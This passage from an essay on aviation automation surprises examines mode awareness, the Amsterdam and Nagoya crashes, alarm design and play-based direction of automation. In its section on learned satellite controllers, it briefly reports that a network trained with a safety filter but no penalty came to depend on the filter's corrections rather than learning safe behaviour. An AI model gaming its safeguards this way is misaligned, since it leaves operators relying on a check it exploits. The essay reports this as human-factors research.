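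Flight 1951 is not fully independent evidence for Woods and Sarter's account. Sidney Dekker, who later wrote *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* with Woods, studied the crew's behaviour for the Board in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009). The explanation of why three pilots missed what the flight recorder data shows depends on theory, although the data itself does not.

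### Where pilots look, and what they take in

Eye-tracking shows more directly what pilots monitor. In a 2007 study by Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens, 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour simulator flight. *What's it doing now?* (2000), a talk by Mumaw, who was then at Boeing, appears to describe the same experiment. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew from San Francisco to Los Angeles while the researchers recorded their eye movements. The researchers put false mode labels on the display, twice for pitch and once for the autothrottle, to see whether the pilots would notice. Afterwards they tested what the pilots knew about the modes.

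One event left the aircraft cruising in a mode called VNAV ALT, which holds the present altitude. To begin descending automatically at the planned point, it had to be in VNAV PTH, which follows the computed path. Mumaw and Billman report that only four of the 20 pilots made sure the aircraft was in the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine looked directly at the label for the wrong mode and did nothing. Many pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

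Those nine pilots are the best evidence that observability requires more than putting data on a screen. The label was visible to them, and telling them to look more carefully would not have helped. Mumaw and Billman cannot say whether the pilots failed to register the VNAV mode or did not know how it would affect the aircraft. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, almost half of the viewers following the action in a video failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through it. Mumaw and Billman add that pilots sometimes think about a holiday or a family matter while looking at an instrument.

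The study shows how monitoring fails but not how often it fails on real flights. The researchers packed an hour with unusual events, and in the setup Mumaw describes, the pilot who would normally have monitored acted as an experimenter. In a real crew, that pilot might notice the wrong mode.

It is uncertain how much protection the second pilot gives. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews. With the autopilot on, the flying pilot spent less time looking at the attitude display and more at the navigation display. The monitoring pilot's attention shifted in the same direction instead of compensating. When both pilots look at the same displays, they miss the same information, so the second pilot is a weaker safeguard than the number of pilots suggests.

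Another approach is to use signals that pilots can notice without looking directly at them. Reading a mode label requires the fovea, the small part of the retina that sees fine detail, and a pilot can point it at only one thing at a time. Pilots cannot read abbreviations at the edge of the visual field, but they can detect a change in brightness or movement there. *Peripheral visual feedback* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2001) therefore compared the existing labels, in a simulator, with two kinds of peripheral signal for changes the pilot had not commanded. It concluded that peripheral feedback is a powerful way to help people direct their attention. Sklar and Sarter had tested tactile cues in 1999, also in a simulator, and Sarter considered both methods promising.

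A flash or vibration when a mode changes could have alerted the seven pilots in the eye-tracking study who did not look at the mode label and did not notice that the mode was wrong. It would have done less for the nine who looked at the label but took no action, unless it also made clear that the aircraft was not going to descend.

### What a better display would show

Woods and Sarter ask for displays that emphasise transitions, show what will happen next, and present patterns that a pilot can take in at a glance. On Flight 1951, a display built around transitions would have highlighted the autothrottle's change of mode instead of just replacing one abbreviation with another. A predictive display might have shown that thrust would stay at idle until touchdown, which would have looked wrong at 2,000 feet even to a crew that wanted idle thrust at that moment. The needle on an old round speed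 dial is a simple example of a pattern, since a practised pilot can see from its position alone that something is wrong.

For vertical navigation, Woods and Sarter suggest a side view of the planned path as a counterpart to the moving map, though they admit that it is much harder to design. Barshi also wants systems to show when the conditions for an expected transition are not in place, which bears directly on the 747 experiment. When an aircraft approaches its descent point in VNAV ALT, the conditions for the expected descent are not in place, but the current mode is stable and its label is accurate, so a display that shows only states and changes has nothing new to show.

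Automation that compensates silently needs to show the crew how hard it is working. Woods and Sarter want a crew to know when the automation is struggling to handle a situation, when its actions are becoming extreme, and when a person and a machine are competing for a control surface, as at Nagoya. The usual solution is an alarm that goes off when a value crosses a fixed threshold. They object that designers often choose a threshold that triggers the alarm too late or too early. On Flight 1951, the amber airspeed box began to flash at 126 knots, 18 knots below the selected speed and only nine seconds before the stick shaker activated.

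Moving the threshold does not solve the problem. An earlier alarm gives more warning but also goes off more often when no action is needed, so people learn to ignore it. A later alarm avoids this, but the crew may take its silence to mean that all is well. Norman considered the spread of unreliable single-threshold alarms a good example of how not to inform people.

Graded feedback avoids having to choose a single moment to warn the crew. Suppose an autopilot is using a tenth of its available correction to keep the wings level, then a third, then two thirds. A display could show this share continuously and make it more prominent as it rises, so the crew would see the trend long before the autopilot reached its limit. Woods and Sarter recommend this kind of gradual or staged escalation, but they leave its hardest parts open. The same correction may be ordinary in turbulence and alarming in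 smooth air, so the display has to account for the conditions as well as the size of the correction.

### Whether more information distracts

People who want more feedback from automation largely agree that cockpits already have too many signals and that each new one competes with the rest. Norman complained that existing attempts at feedback either gave too little information or turned into a nagging "back-seat driver". Woods and Sarter list voice alerts that sound in the wrong situations, frequent false alarms, and loud warnings that a busy crew wants to silence first. They write that a sound played whenever the automation adjusts the trim may well convey too much, because pilots need to hear about unusual effort, not every movement. They also oppose adding an alarm for each problem as it comes up, because the extra data makes it harder to find the part that matters.

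They can answer that, by their definition, a display that adds clutter lowers observability because it takes more mental effort to read. This answer is consistent, but it can make the theory too easy to defend, because any display's success or failure can be explained afterward as a rise or fall in observability. To avoid this circular reasoning, designers have to predict which changes people will notice with a given display, then test the prediction with people who have other work to do.

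Research on autonomous software calls a related property transparency, which has no single definition. Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021), in *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, use a definition from an engineering standard: transparency means giving honest information about the causes of an action, in a form and at a level of detail that are meaningful to the recipient. An honest log of every internal step could fail this definition if the recipient couldn't make sense of it.

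In one language for programming agents that pursue goals by choosing among stored plans, an agent originally dropped a task from its list both when it succeeded and when it failed, so a person watching could not tell which had happened. An extension of the language gives each task a status (pending, active, success or failure) and an estimate of progress, which is the number of steps taken so far divided by the length of the current plan. In one example, an agent on the third of four steps is 75 percent done. If that step fails and the agent switches to the second step of a five-step plan, the estimate falls to 40 percent.

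Archibald and colleagues also separated showing information from directing attention to it. In their example, when a drone with a failing engine lands and parks itself, this triggers a message giving its location to a human partner, who need not be watching the status list. In principle, this addresses the worry about distraction, because routine progress stays in the background and the agent interrupts only for states marked as important.

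Archibald and colleagues checked mathematically that the model behaves as intended, for instance that a completed task always ends with the status "success". The check involved no participants, so it cannot show whether a human partner would read a fall from 75 to 40 percent as a change of plan or as a faulty estimate, or would notice it at all while busy. The approach also depends on programmers knowing beforehand which states deserve an interruption, which is close to the problem Norman could not solve in 1989. Archibald and colleagues leave a survey of what people most need to see for later work.

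## Difficult-to-direct automation and what it takes to change its course

A crew that can see exactly what its automation is doing may still be unable to change it. Woods and Sarter call visibility "only one side of the coin". In their view, people who can see what is wrong with a machine's solution are not much better off if they can influence it only by taking over manually.

Directability has two parts, giving the automation a new aim and stopping an action already under way. Pilots ask about the first with "How do I get it to do what I want?" and about the second with "How do I stop it doing this?" A machine can be good at one and poor at the other. Many washing machines stop at the press of a button but have no way to shorten a cycle that has already started.

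### The steps of a redirection

To redirect automation, a person has to know that a suitable option exists, find the control for it, enter the change, and confirm that it took effect. A pilot dialling a new heading does all of this in a few seconds. When the function is less familiar and time is short, any of these steps can fail.

Pilots may not know all their options because training covers only some of them. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught a basic set of modes and left pilots to learn the rest in airline service. Airlines disagreed about which modes were basic, and the ones they left for later could be the hardest to learn. A pilot who knows only one way to get a result tends to keep trying it. Woods and Sarter heard of crews who struggled too long with one mode when a more direct method was available. When asked why they hadn't turned it off, these pilots would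 say that it wasn't doing what it was supposed to, so they had tried to make it do what they had programmed.

The control is harder to find than it should be because modes that do the same job have different names on different flight decks. Entering the change also takes time. At an approach speed of 140 knots, the aircraft covers about a kilometre in the 15 seconds a pilot might spend typing. Most of the override problems in the survey Olson reported arose at this step.

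Confirming the change depends on observability. If the automation does not act on an entry, the only sign may be that nothing happens, which is as hard to notice as it was on Flight 1951. A failure at this step can do more harm than a failure at the others, because the pilot then acts believing that the automation is following the new instruction.

### Clumsy automation

Earl Wiener used the term "clumsy automation" for systems that save work when there is little to do and add work when there is already too much. The flight management system, for example, needs almost no attention during cruise, when the pilots have time to spare. Near the airport, a controller may assign a different runway, and one of the pilots has to look down, enter the new runway and check whether the computer has deleted any altitude limits. The crew must also slow the aircraft, set the flaps, answer the radio and run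 a checklist.

Crews most need to give the automation new instructions when the situation already demands the most attention, so they have to operate the interface while handling the problem. Such a system can reduce a flight's average workload while raising its peak, so it would look successful in a trial that measured only the average.

Crews and airlines work around clumsy automation. Some told Woods and Sarter that they didn't use certain features, or had "handled that problem with a policy". These adaptations are a large part of why clumsy automation seldom causes an accident. But they work best in situations someone has foreseen, and a crew that has always avoided a function gets no practice in getting out of it.

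### China Airlines Flight 140

The crash at Nagoya shows how several attempts to redirect an autopilot can fail within a minute. On the evening of 26 April 1994, the copilot of the Airbus A300-600R was flying the approach by hand. According to the Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), he accidentally triggered the go-around lever at about 1,070 feet. This lever sits just below the knob of the thrust lever, and pilots move their fingers in the same direction to trigger it as they do to pull back the thrust lever.

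Thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off above the glide path. Within five seconds the captain pointed out that the copilot had triggered the lever, and he soon told him to "disengage it". Twice more in the next 35 seconds he said that the aircraft was in go-around mode. The label on the display therefore worked, at least for the captain. He wanted to continue the landing, and the difficulty was getting the automation to do so.

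Thirteen seconds after the slip, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. The Commission could not establish who did it, but thought the crew might have hoped to select land mode and let the autopilots bring the aircraft back to the glide path. Instead, the autopilots engaged in go-around mode, which commands a climb, while the copilot was pushing the control wheel forward to descend.

The copilot's push kept the autopilots from raising the elevator, but they still controlled the horizontal stabiliser. In about 18 seconds they moved it from 5.3 degrees nose-up to 12.3 degrees, close to its limit. Over the same period his push increased the elevator's nose-down angle from 3.5 degrees to 8.5. A degree of stabiliser movement has much more effect than a degree of elevator movement. At first the two inputs still roughly cancelled out, and when the copilot reduced thrust, the aircraft began to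 descend as he wanted. The crew could see the flight path improving while the aircraft became steadily harder to control.

The pilots appear to have tried to change the mode, but the Commission concluded that they probably used only the land mode button, which could not cancel a go-around. The pilot first had to select a different vertical mode and a different horizontal mode. The operating manual did not explain this properly. If a pilot changed only the vertical mode, the words "GO AROUND" disappeared from the display although part of the function was still active, so even a pilot who checked the result could have been misled.

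Pushing the wheel did not switch the autopilots off either. In most modes on this aircraft, a push of 15 kilograms-force (about 33 pounds) disconnected the autopilot, but not in go-around mode or during the last part of an automatic landing. In those modes, a push overrode the autopilot's control of the elevator, but the autopilot still controlled the stabiliser and moved it to counter the push. The harder and longer the pilot pushed, the further out of trim the aircraft became.

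The crew had some reason to expect otherwise. The same aircraft allowed pilots to help the autopilot by pushing on the wheel while the autopilot was capturing the glide path, and the captain had previously flown Boeing 747s. The Commission thought either experience could have led him to believe that the copilot could safely overpower the autopilots. The manual described the override as protection against a malfunctioning autopilot and warned pilots not to use it against one that was working normally, but it gave no criterion for telling the two situations apart.

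The cockpit recorder picked up sounds, probably of the copilot pressing the electric trim switch three times, presumably to reduce the force on the wheel. This switch normally moves the stabiliser, but it had no effect while an autopilot was on.

The copilot disconnected both autopilots 44 seconds after triggering the lever. This worked immediately, but the stabiliser stayed where the autopilots had left it. He told the captain, "Sir, I still cannot push it down." As the aircraft slowed, its angle of attack grew until a protective function called alpha floor added thrust to prevent a stall. With the stabiliser so far out of trim, the extra thrust pitched the nose up further.

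The captain took over and pushed the wheel fully forward, but the aircraft climbed. He then gave up the landing and added thrust for a go-around, which raised the nose again. The nose reached about 53 degrees above the horizon, extreme but well short of the near-vertical attitude in Olson's account. The aircraft stalled and hit the ground 100 seconds after the copilot's slip. Seven of the 271 people aboard survived.

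After the autopilots were off, the trim switch would have brought the nose down, but the captain used it only intermittently. The Commission took this as a sign that he did not know the stabiliser's position. Airbus had originally designed a sound that played whenever the stabiliser moved. The British regulator asked for less of it in the final seconds of automatic landings, because it sounded too much then, and Airbus removed it whenever an autopilot was in command. The regulator's complaint was reasonable, but the change left the crew with small indicators and turning wheels on the centre pedestal to show what the stabiliser was doing, in a dark cockpit at night.

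The crew contributed a good deal to the accident. The captain gave vague instructions and took over late, and the copilot did not report the heavy force on the wheel or his inability to change the mode. They could also have accepted the go-around and tried the landing again. The evidence is mixed on whether better training would prevent such errors. In 1992 an instructor had ticked off a demonstration of this same misuse of the autopilot in go-around mode on the copilot's simulator checklist. The Commission could not find out how the copilot had practised it, and the captain's checklist did not include it.

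Pilots of Airbus aircraft had experienced the same conflict between wheel and stabiliser in three serious incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In June 1993 Airbus offered airlines a modification that let a 15-kilogram push on the wheel disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode as well, provided the aircraft was above 400 feet. Airbus classed the modification as "recommended", and China Airlines decided to install it when its flight control computers next needed repair. None needed repair in the ten months before the crash. The Commission believed the modification would have prevented the dangerous trim condition.

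Authorities in several countries made it mandatory afterwards. The US National Transportation Safety Board wanted to go further and have the autopilot disconnect after a specified push at any altitude and in any mode. The drawback is that an accidental push near the ground would disconnect an autopilot that is working properly. The advantage is that pilots could disconnect the autopilot by doing what they do by instinct, without having to remember which modes are exceptions.

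### Why an off switch is not enough

An off switch prevents further actions but does not reverse earlier ones. At Nagoya, the switch worked as its designers intended, but the copilot still had an aircraft he could not push down. Airbus acknowledged the difficulty in a notice to airlines after the crash. It recommended disconnecting the autopilots or selecting another mode to escape from a go-around, but warned that disconnecting could leave the aircraft hazardously out of trim. Boeing 737 MAX crews who had switched off the electric trim faced a related problem with the hand-turned trim wheel, and a user who interrupts an AI agent may likewise be left with a half-finished task.

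Woods and Sarter object more generally to systems that offer only full automation or full manual control. They compare such a system to a colleague who offers only "either you do it or I'll do it". If the machine keeps the job, it doesn't use what the person knows about the situation, even though it may be unreliable in circumstances its designers did not foresee. If the person takes over, they do so as the situation worsens, and they lose the machine's help with calculating, comparing and planning. Woods and Sarter found that this arrangement worked poorly in aviation, space operations and electronic troubleshooting.

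Suppose software recommends an airport for an aircraft with a sick passenger, and a dispatcher knows a reason to prefer another. If the dispatcher can only accept the recommendation or switch off the software, rejecting one bad suggestion also means losing its comparison of weather, runways and distances. The dispatcher needs to be able to correct one assumption and have the software redo the comparison.

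Some instructors instead emphasise turning the automation off. Woods and Sarter heard the comment that "the most important thing to learn is when to click it off". An off switch is simple and works even when the pilot doesn't know why the automation is misbehaving. Pilots have to learn intermediate controls, and each new one adds to the modes and options that Woods and Sarter themselves consider excessive. Flight 140 gives this view some support. Seven seconds after the autopilots came on, the stabiliser had moved only 1.4 degrees, so a pilot who disconnected them then would have had little to undo.

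But this solution requires people to recognize early that they need it, and crews who think one more button press will fix the problem tend to wait. Intermediate controls are most useful when the automation is mostly right and needs a correction. They are a poor substitute for a quick disconnect when the automation is flying the aircraft the wrong way. A design needs both, and the intermediate controls have to be few and familiar enough to use under pressure.

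### Setting limits, changing priorities and calling plays

A supervisor can direct automation without taking over by limiting what it may do, or by changing how much weight it gives to competing goals such as speed and fuel. The human-factors researchers Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed another option, modelled on a sports team's playbook. A coach calls a play by name, and the players know from practice what to do. Similarly, a supervisor can call a prepared plan that divides the tasks between person and machine, and adjust it if necessary. This makes changes easier to enter, because one selection replaces a long series of instructions.

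In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues describe a NASA test of these ideas. Four airline dispatchers and two pilots each monitored up to 30 simulated aircraft from a ground station. When an aircraft had to divert because of bad weather, a technical fault or a medical emergency, the participants used a planning program that ranked the possible airports. Each participant had about three and a half hours of training, then worked through two 50-minute scenarios with about six diversions each, one with a basic version of the station and one with an enhanced version.

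The station had 13 plays. When the operator called the medical emergency play, for instance, the planner gave more weight to arrival time and nearby medical care. In one example it ranked Cheyenne above Denver. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but Cheyenne had a trauma centre three nautical miles from its airport. The enhanced version showed the operator these factors and their weights. An operator who thought arrival time mattered more could raise its weight and run the search again. The enhanced version also displayed a checklist with the operator's tasks in white and the automation's in blue.

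All six participants preferred the enhanced station. On a scale from 1 for the basic version to 9 for the enhanced one, their average rating was 8.5. They also reported significantly more confidence, in the statistical sense, that the diversions they chose were appropriate. Their average confidence was 7.83 out of 9 with the enhanced station and 6.33 with the basic one. They rated the adjustable weights 8.33 on average for usefulness in choosing an airport. One participant liked being able to see the reason for a recommendation and change the variables behind it.

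These results show that people liked being able to direct the planner. They don't show whether people directed it well, because all of the measures are ratings, and confidence in a decision can rise without the decision improving. Participants' ratings of the planner's own recommendations also rose, from 5.33 to 6.67, but with six people this difference could easily be chance. The enhanced version changed several things at once, so the clearer display may have improved the ratings as much as the adjustable weights did. The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of plays because, by Brandt and colleagues' description, participants started the planner by selecting a play in both versions. The enhanced version added the electronic checklist in place of the basic version's paper list.

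In a slide presentation of the same study, under the same title, Brandt, Russell and colleagues list what still needed work. Participants did not always understand what a play was meant to achieve. The plays were simple checklists without branches for changed circumstances, and they divided tasks between person and machine too rigidly. The system also had limited ability to suggest alternatives.

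These weaknesses matter most when no play fits. Suppose a passenger falls ill on an aircraft that also has a mechanical fault. A play for either problem sets weights and divides tasks without accounting for the other. The operator has to choose the nearest match, work out which settings are wrong and correct them, which may take longer than starting without a play. If the operator doesn't notice the mismatch, the automation will carry out a plan designed for a different emergency. The NASA study could not measure the effect of a poor match, because its designers wrote the plays to match the events in their scenarios.

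Plays also require automation that people can instruct in terms they understand, such as "favour the nearest hospital". Such automation is harder to build when the controller is a neural network that learned by trial and error. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Air Force Research Laboratory project to develop such controllers for satellites that inspect other satellites. It lists inflexibility, "including lack of directability", among the barriers to trust in this technology.

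A network of this kind takes in measurements such as the satellite's position and speed, and outputs commands to thrust or rotate. It has no separate setting for "stay further away" or "save fuel" unless its developers add one. In the project's basic design, the operator chooses among controllers that engineers trained on the ground before the mission. The operator can also set safety limits in a separate program, which checks each command from the network and alters any that would break a limit. If the satellite's behaviour is still unacceptable, the operator can override the network with scripted commands.

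Safety limits are better at stopping an action than at changing the controller's aim. A satellite that reaches a limit may keep pushing against it, because the network is still directed only at the behaviour its training rewarded. In the project's experiments, a network trained with the safety program active, but with no penalty for triggering corrections, came to depend on those corrections in risky states instead of learning to behave safely.

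The project also trained controllers over a range of weightings for goals such as saving fuel and completing the inspection, so that an operator could change priorities more directly during a mission. In simulation, the controllers followed the chosen weights and used significantly less fuel than ordinary learned controllers, while still inspecting the target well. This is similar to the adjustable weights in NASA's planner, but the developers have to decide before training which priorities an operator can change. For anything else, the operator has only the safety limits, another pre-trained controller or the scripted override, which is close to the all-or-nothing takeover that Woods and Sarter criticised. Hobbs and colleagues built a prototype interface for these controls but left studies with operators to future work, so it is not yet known whether a person could use them in time.

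## How the three properties combine to cause accidents

The accidents that Woods and Sarter describe tend to begin with a small problem, such as a false sensor reading or a pilot entering a number in the wrong mode. The automation's model then no longer matches the world or what the crew intend. The automation acts on that model, and nothing on the displays catches the crew's attention. They find out when the aircraft does something odd, so they start looking for the cause late and have to redirect the automation with whatever height, speed or time is left. If it doesn't respond as they expect, or if they run out of time, they crash.

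On Flight 1951, the autothrottle's model of the world was false because the altimeter wrongly indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. Automation can also do something the crew don't want when its model is correct. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed several miles short of the runway at Strasbourg, in France. According to Olson, the crew tried to program a three-degree glide path, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated their entry as a command to descend at 3,300 feet a minute. A better altimeter would have helped only at Amsterdam, but both crews believed that the automation was doing one thing when it was doing another. Woods and Sarter therefore begin their account of automation surprise with this misunderstanding, whatever its cause.

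Woods and Sarter call the wider pattern a "going sour" accident, a term from research on operating-room incidents. A minor event creates a situation that the crew could recover from, but the people and the automation together make it dangerous through a series of omissions, misjudgements and misunderstandings. Aviation classes many such crashes as "controlled flight into terrain", in which a working aircraft hits the ground. Woods and Sarter suggest "managed flight into terrain" for some of them, because the automation was flying and the crew were supervising it.

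These accidents are rare, partly because skilled crews usually stop the sequence. An accident also requires several other problems at once, such as fatigue, poor communication between the pilots, an unusual situation that training did not cover, or small mistakes that add up. Strong, silent automation that is difficult to direct can therefore fly for years without an accident. But it makes ordinary errors harder to recover from, and the crew's skill hides this. Olson adds that pilots can learn the wrong lesson from a surprise that ends well, and then start the next flight with a false idea of the automation.

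### Three conditions for surprise

Woods and Sarter found that automation surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide:

- The automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction from a person.
- The person's mental model, meaning their understanding of how the automation behaves in different situations, has gaps.
- The feedback about what the automation is doing and will do next is weak.

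An autopilot may abandon a selected climb rate to protect the airspeed. A pilot who had just pressed a button would be watching for some kind of change, and one who knew the protective logic well would expect this change as the speed fell. A display that showed the change coming could alert even a pilot who had never heard of the logic. A pilot with none of these advantages is the most likely to be surprised.

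Woods and Sarter do not claim that every surprise needs all three conditions. For example, a pilot who makes a mode error has given the automation an instruction but is still surprised by the result.

The conditions overlap only partly with the properties in "strong, silent, difficult to direct". Weak feedback is the same as silence, but acting without an instruction is autonomy, not authority, and none of the conditions involves directability. The conditions explain how people come to be surprised, while authority and directability mostly determine how much harm the surprise does. For example, a coffee machine with a confusing timer could meet all three conditions without hurting anyone.

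### Whether there is enough time

A simple calculation shows how a surprise can become an accident. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a faulty function pushes an aircraft down at 100 feet a second, and the crew can lose 3,000 feet before it is too late to pull out. That gives them 30 seconds. If they need 10 seconds to notice the problem, 12 to understand it and 12 to redirect the automation, they need 34 seconds in all and will crash. To recover, they need:

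*margin ÷ rate of loss > time to notice + time to understand + time to redirect*

A display that let them notice in 3 seconds would bring the total down to 27 seconds, and they would recover. They would also recover if they still took 10 seconds to notice but had a control that let them redirect the automation in 5. Halving the rate at which the function can push the aircraft down would give them 60 seconds, which is enough without any other improvement.

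Observability affects how long the crew takes to notice and understand a problem, directability affects how long they take to redirect the automation, and authority affects how fast the safety margin disappears. Because accident risk depends on all three together, a good result on one can make up for a poor result on another, and a property that did no harm in one design can be fatal in the next. For example, a crew that needs 34 seconds to recover is safe with a function that leaves 60 seconds. If an engineer doubles the function's authority and this halves the available time to 30 seconds, the crew can no longer recover in time, even with the same displays and controls.

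To recover, the crew must also be able to overpower the automation or stop it. If the automation controls a more powerful surface than the pilot does and the pilot cannot switch it off, extra time won't help. The crew can also lose the ability to overpower it, as happened at Nagoya, or regain it only after a delay, as happened on Flight 72.

The calculation also assumes a steady rate of loss. Suppose instead that the descent starts at zero and speeds up by 10 feet a second every second. The aircraft would lose only 45 feet in the first 3 seconds and 500 feet in the first 10, but it would lose the full 3,000 by about 24.5 seconds. A crew that noticed in 3 seconds would still need 27 seconds in total, which is too long. They would also need the faster control, which would cut the total to 20 seconds and the loss to 2,000 feet. Because the aircraft loses little height in the early seconds, when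 noticing would help most, crews who rely on its behaviour to detect a problem will tend to find out late.

A pilot can sometimes switch off the automation without first understanding what it was doing. If a crew takes 10 seconds to notice a problem and 3 seconds to switch off the function causing it, they have dealt with that function in 13 seconds. This helps only if a person can still fly the aircraft from the state the automation left it in.

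### Why the times get longer when it matters

According to Woods and Sarter's escalation principle, a crew needs more information and coordination as trouble worsens or events speed up.

In the invented example, the times on the right of the formula therefore depend on the emergency. Suppose the new display lets the crew notice the fault in 3 seconds, but the fault also sets off several alarms, and sorting through them raises the time to understand from 12 seconds to 16. The total is now 31 seconds, and the crew are too late again. A test with the fault alone would not have revealed this delay.

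The surprise can also slow the crew down. Startling and surprising events may significantly impair pilots' performance, and *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) proposes a model of how pilots respond to them. A late discovery may make this worse. A researcher quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit safety organisation, explained that when a deviation builds slowly, a delayed reaction can get the crew into trouble and may itself cause the startle.

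Crews also differ in how quickly they recover. If the average crew needs 27 seconds to recover and has 30, a crew four seconds slower than average will crash. An average from a simulator trial therefore isn't enough for designers who want almost every crew to recover. They have to plan for slow, tired and distracted pilots.

### The eight combinations

If each property is either high or low, there are eight combinations. The table gives the likely result of each when the automation is wrong.

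| Authority | Observability | Directability | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | High | The supervisor sees a small error and corrects it. |
| Low | High | Low | The supervisor sees the error but has to put up with it, as with a washing machine that cannot shorten a cycle. |
| Low | Low | High | The error is easy to correct but may go unnoticed, as when the flight management computer deletes altitude limits. |
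| Low | Low | Low | Small errors build up unnoticed and take a lot of work to undo. |
| High | High | High | The supervisor can step in early, unless the automation acts faster than a person can react. |
| High | High | Low | The supervisor knows what is wrong but cannot change it in time. The captain at Nagoya knew which mode was active. |
| High | Low | High | The supervisor has the means to recover but starts late, as in the 1985 dive of the China Airlines 747. |
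| High | Low | Low | The supervisor starts late and then has trouble redirecting the automation. |

The last row is the pattern Woods and Sarter's phrase describes. Real systems are harder to sort because each property is a matter of degree, and a system can display some information while hiding other information. The A300 at Nagoya displayed its mode clearly but gave the crew little indication of the stabiliser's position, so it also belongs partly in the last row.

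High authority appears in every row where an accident is likely to be severe. Low authority can still be dangerous, because an aircraft that descends too early after losing its altitude limits could hit a mountain.

### Whether to remove silence first

Barshi wants designers of strong automation to get rid of the silence first, because supervisors cannot tell when to step in while the machine is silent.

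The timing calculation supports Barshi's order in two ways. A crew cannot understand or redirect anything until they have noticed it, so a delay in noticing delays everything that follows. Good feedback can also save time before the emergency starts, because a display that shows what is about to happen lets the crew act before the aircraft has lost any height. A better control cannot do this, because the crew won't use it until they know they need it. Olson's view that designers can correct low observability more readily than authority or autonomy also favours Barshi's order.

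But the priority depends on whether the crew spends more time noticing the problem or redirecting the automation. A crew that notices a problem in 3 seconds and then needs 30 to redirect the automation would gain little from a better display. A better display would not have protected the passengers on Flight 72 either, because the functions acted too fast. Barshi's order makes most sense when the automation gives the supervisor time to respond and a workable way to stop it.

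### The A320 studies

Early research on automation surprises looked at aircraft such as the Boeing 737-300. Newer designs had more autonomy and authority, so Woods and Sarter studied how pilots coped with the Airbus A320, then among the most automated airliners. They published the results in two papers with the same main title and different subtitles.

Woods and Sarter (1997) collected operational experiences and automation surprises from A320 pilots for *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*. They identified poor mode awareness as one of the major problems between pilots and automation. A pilot who reads the current mode correctly can still lack mode awareness, because it includes knowing what the automation will do. They treated poor mode awareness as a symptom of a mismatch between people and machines, and inferred that changing the machine's design should change the problems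 pilots have.

Sarter and Woods (2000) then examined that idea in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, using a full-mission simulation, in which pilots fly a whole flight under realistic conditions. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred. Pilots also appeared to have more opportunities to intervene late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggested that the A320's greater autonomy and coupling might be the reason.

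This shift makes sense, because a typical mistake when the pilot has to start every action is to do the wrong thing, but when the automation starts actions itself, the pilot can make a serious mistake by doing nothing. Olson describes the same trend in highly automated aircraft generally, with fewer errors of commission (wrong actions) and more errors of omission (failures to act).

The two papers support each other to some extent. Pilots' stories show that surprises happen in airline service, but the pilots choose which ones to tell. A simulation lets researchers watch what pilots miss, including problems the pilots never knew they had. Sarter and Woods's explanation is weaker than their observation, because they simulated one aircraft type, and it differed from earlier ones in many ways besides autonomy and coupling. They are cautious themselves, using "appear" when they describe the change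 and "possibly" when they describe its cause.

### What the 2013 working group found

The US Federal Aviation Administration published a report on crews and automated flight decks in 1996, with Woods and Sarter among its authors. An industry and government group updated it in the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), which drew on accident and incident reports, interviews with manufacturers and airlines, and observations of normal flights. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the data included 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 9,165 flights on which observers watched the crew between 2001 and 2009.

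The group began by noting that commercial aviation was the safest form of transport in the world, with its lowest accident rate ever, and that automated systems had contributed significantly to this. Anyone who claims that strong automation makes flying more dangerous overall has to explain that record.

The group still found the problems Woods and Sarter had described in the 1990s. Pilots sometimes relied too much on automated systems and could be reluctant to intervene. They continued to confuse modes and to make mistakes when programming the flight management system. One airline described a case that combined several of these difficulties. Crews using one type of flight management system could not correctly program a simple requirement to be at a certain level by a certain point on the route. They could enter it the same way as other altitude restrictions, and it looked right at a glance,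 but the computer then gave wrong guidance.

The group also reported a Boeing survey of airline pilots worldwide that gives some idea of the gaps in their mental models. In their first six months on their current aircraft type, 61 percent repeatedly had difficulty completing tasks with the flight management system. Only 25 percent said they had been adequately prepared. Most took between three and twelve months of airline flying to feel comfortable with the system, so for part of that time they were supervising automation they did not yet fully understand.

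One airline told the group that only about one flight in ten went as the crew had originally programmed it, because controllers changed the rest. In detailed descriptions of normal flights by observers, controllers' interventions during descent, approach and landing caused many problems for crews with poor ratings. These interventions came up in only 16 percent of the descriptions, but more than nine in ten of those cases had an adverse outcome. But nearly 60 percent of the outstanding ratings in this phase also involved a challenge from air traffic control. The best crews knew the modes better and thought ahead.

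This fits the escalation principle, because late changes add work when the crew is already busy. But the added work doesn't determine the outcome, since under the same demand one crew showed that it understood the automation poorly and another showed its skill.

High reliability weakened the checks that crews are supposed to make on each other's entries. The observers found that skipping these checks rarely affected the flight path. The entries were usually correct, so lax checking became normal. One airline called this a "lack of suspicion" and was trying to train its crews to be more suspicious. Barshi similarly asks supervisors for "proper paranoia", which means remembering that a very reliable machine may misbehave at any minute. The working group's data suggest that this advice, though sensible, will be hard to follow, because a pilot who checks every entry for years and finds nothing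 wrong has good evidence that checking is a waste of time.

Sarter and Woods both belonged to the working group, so its findings are not fully independent support for their framework. But the group had more than 30 members, including people from Boeing, Airbus, airlines and the pilots' union, and manufacturers have little reason to exaggerate the flaws in their own equipment. The group also attributed some of the problems at least partly to systems and operations that are inherently complex from the pilot's point of view, whether or not a computer is involved.

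### How often surprises happen

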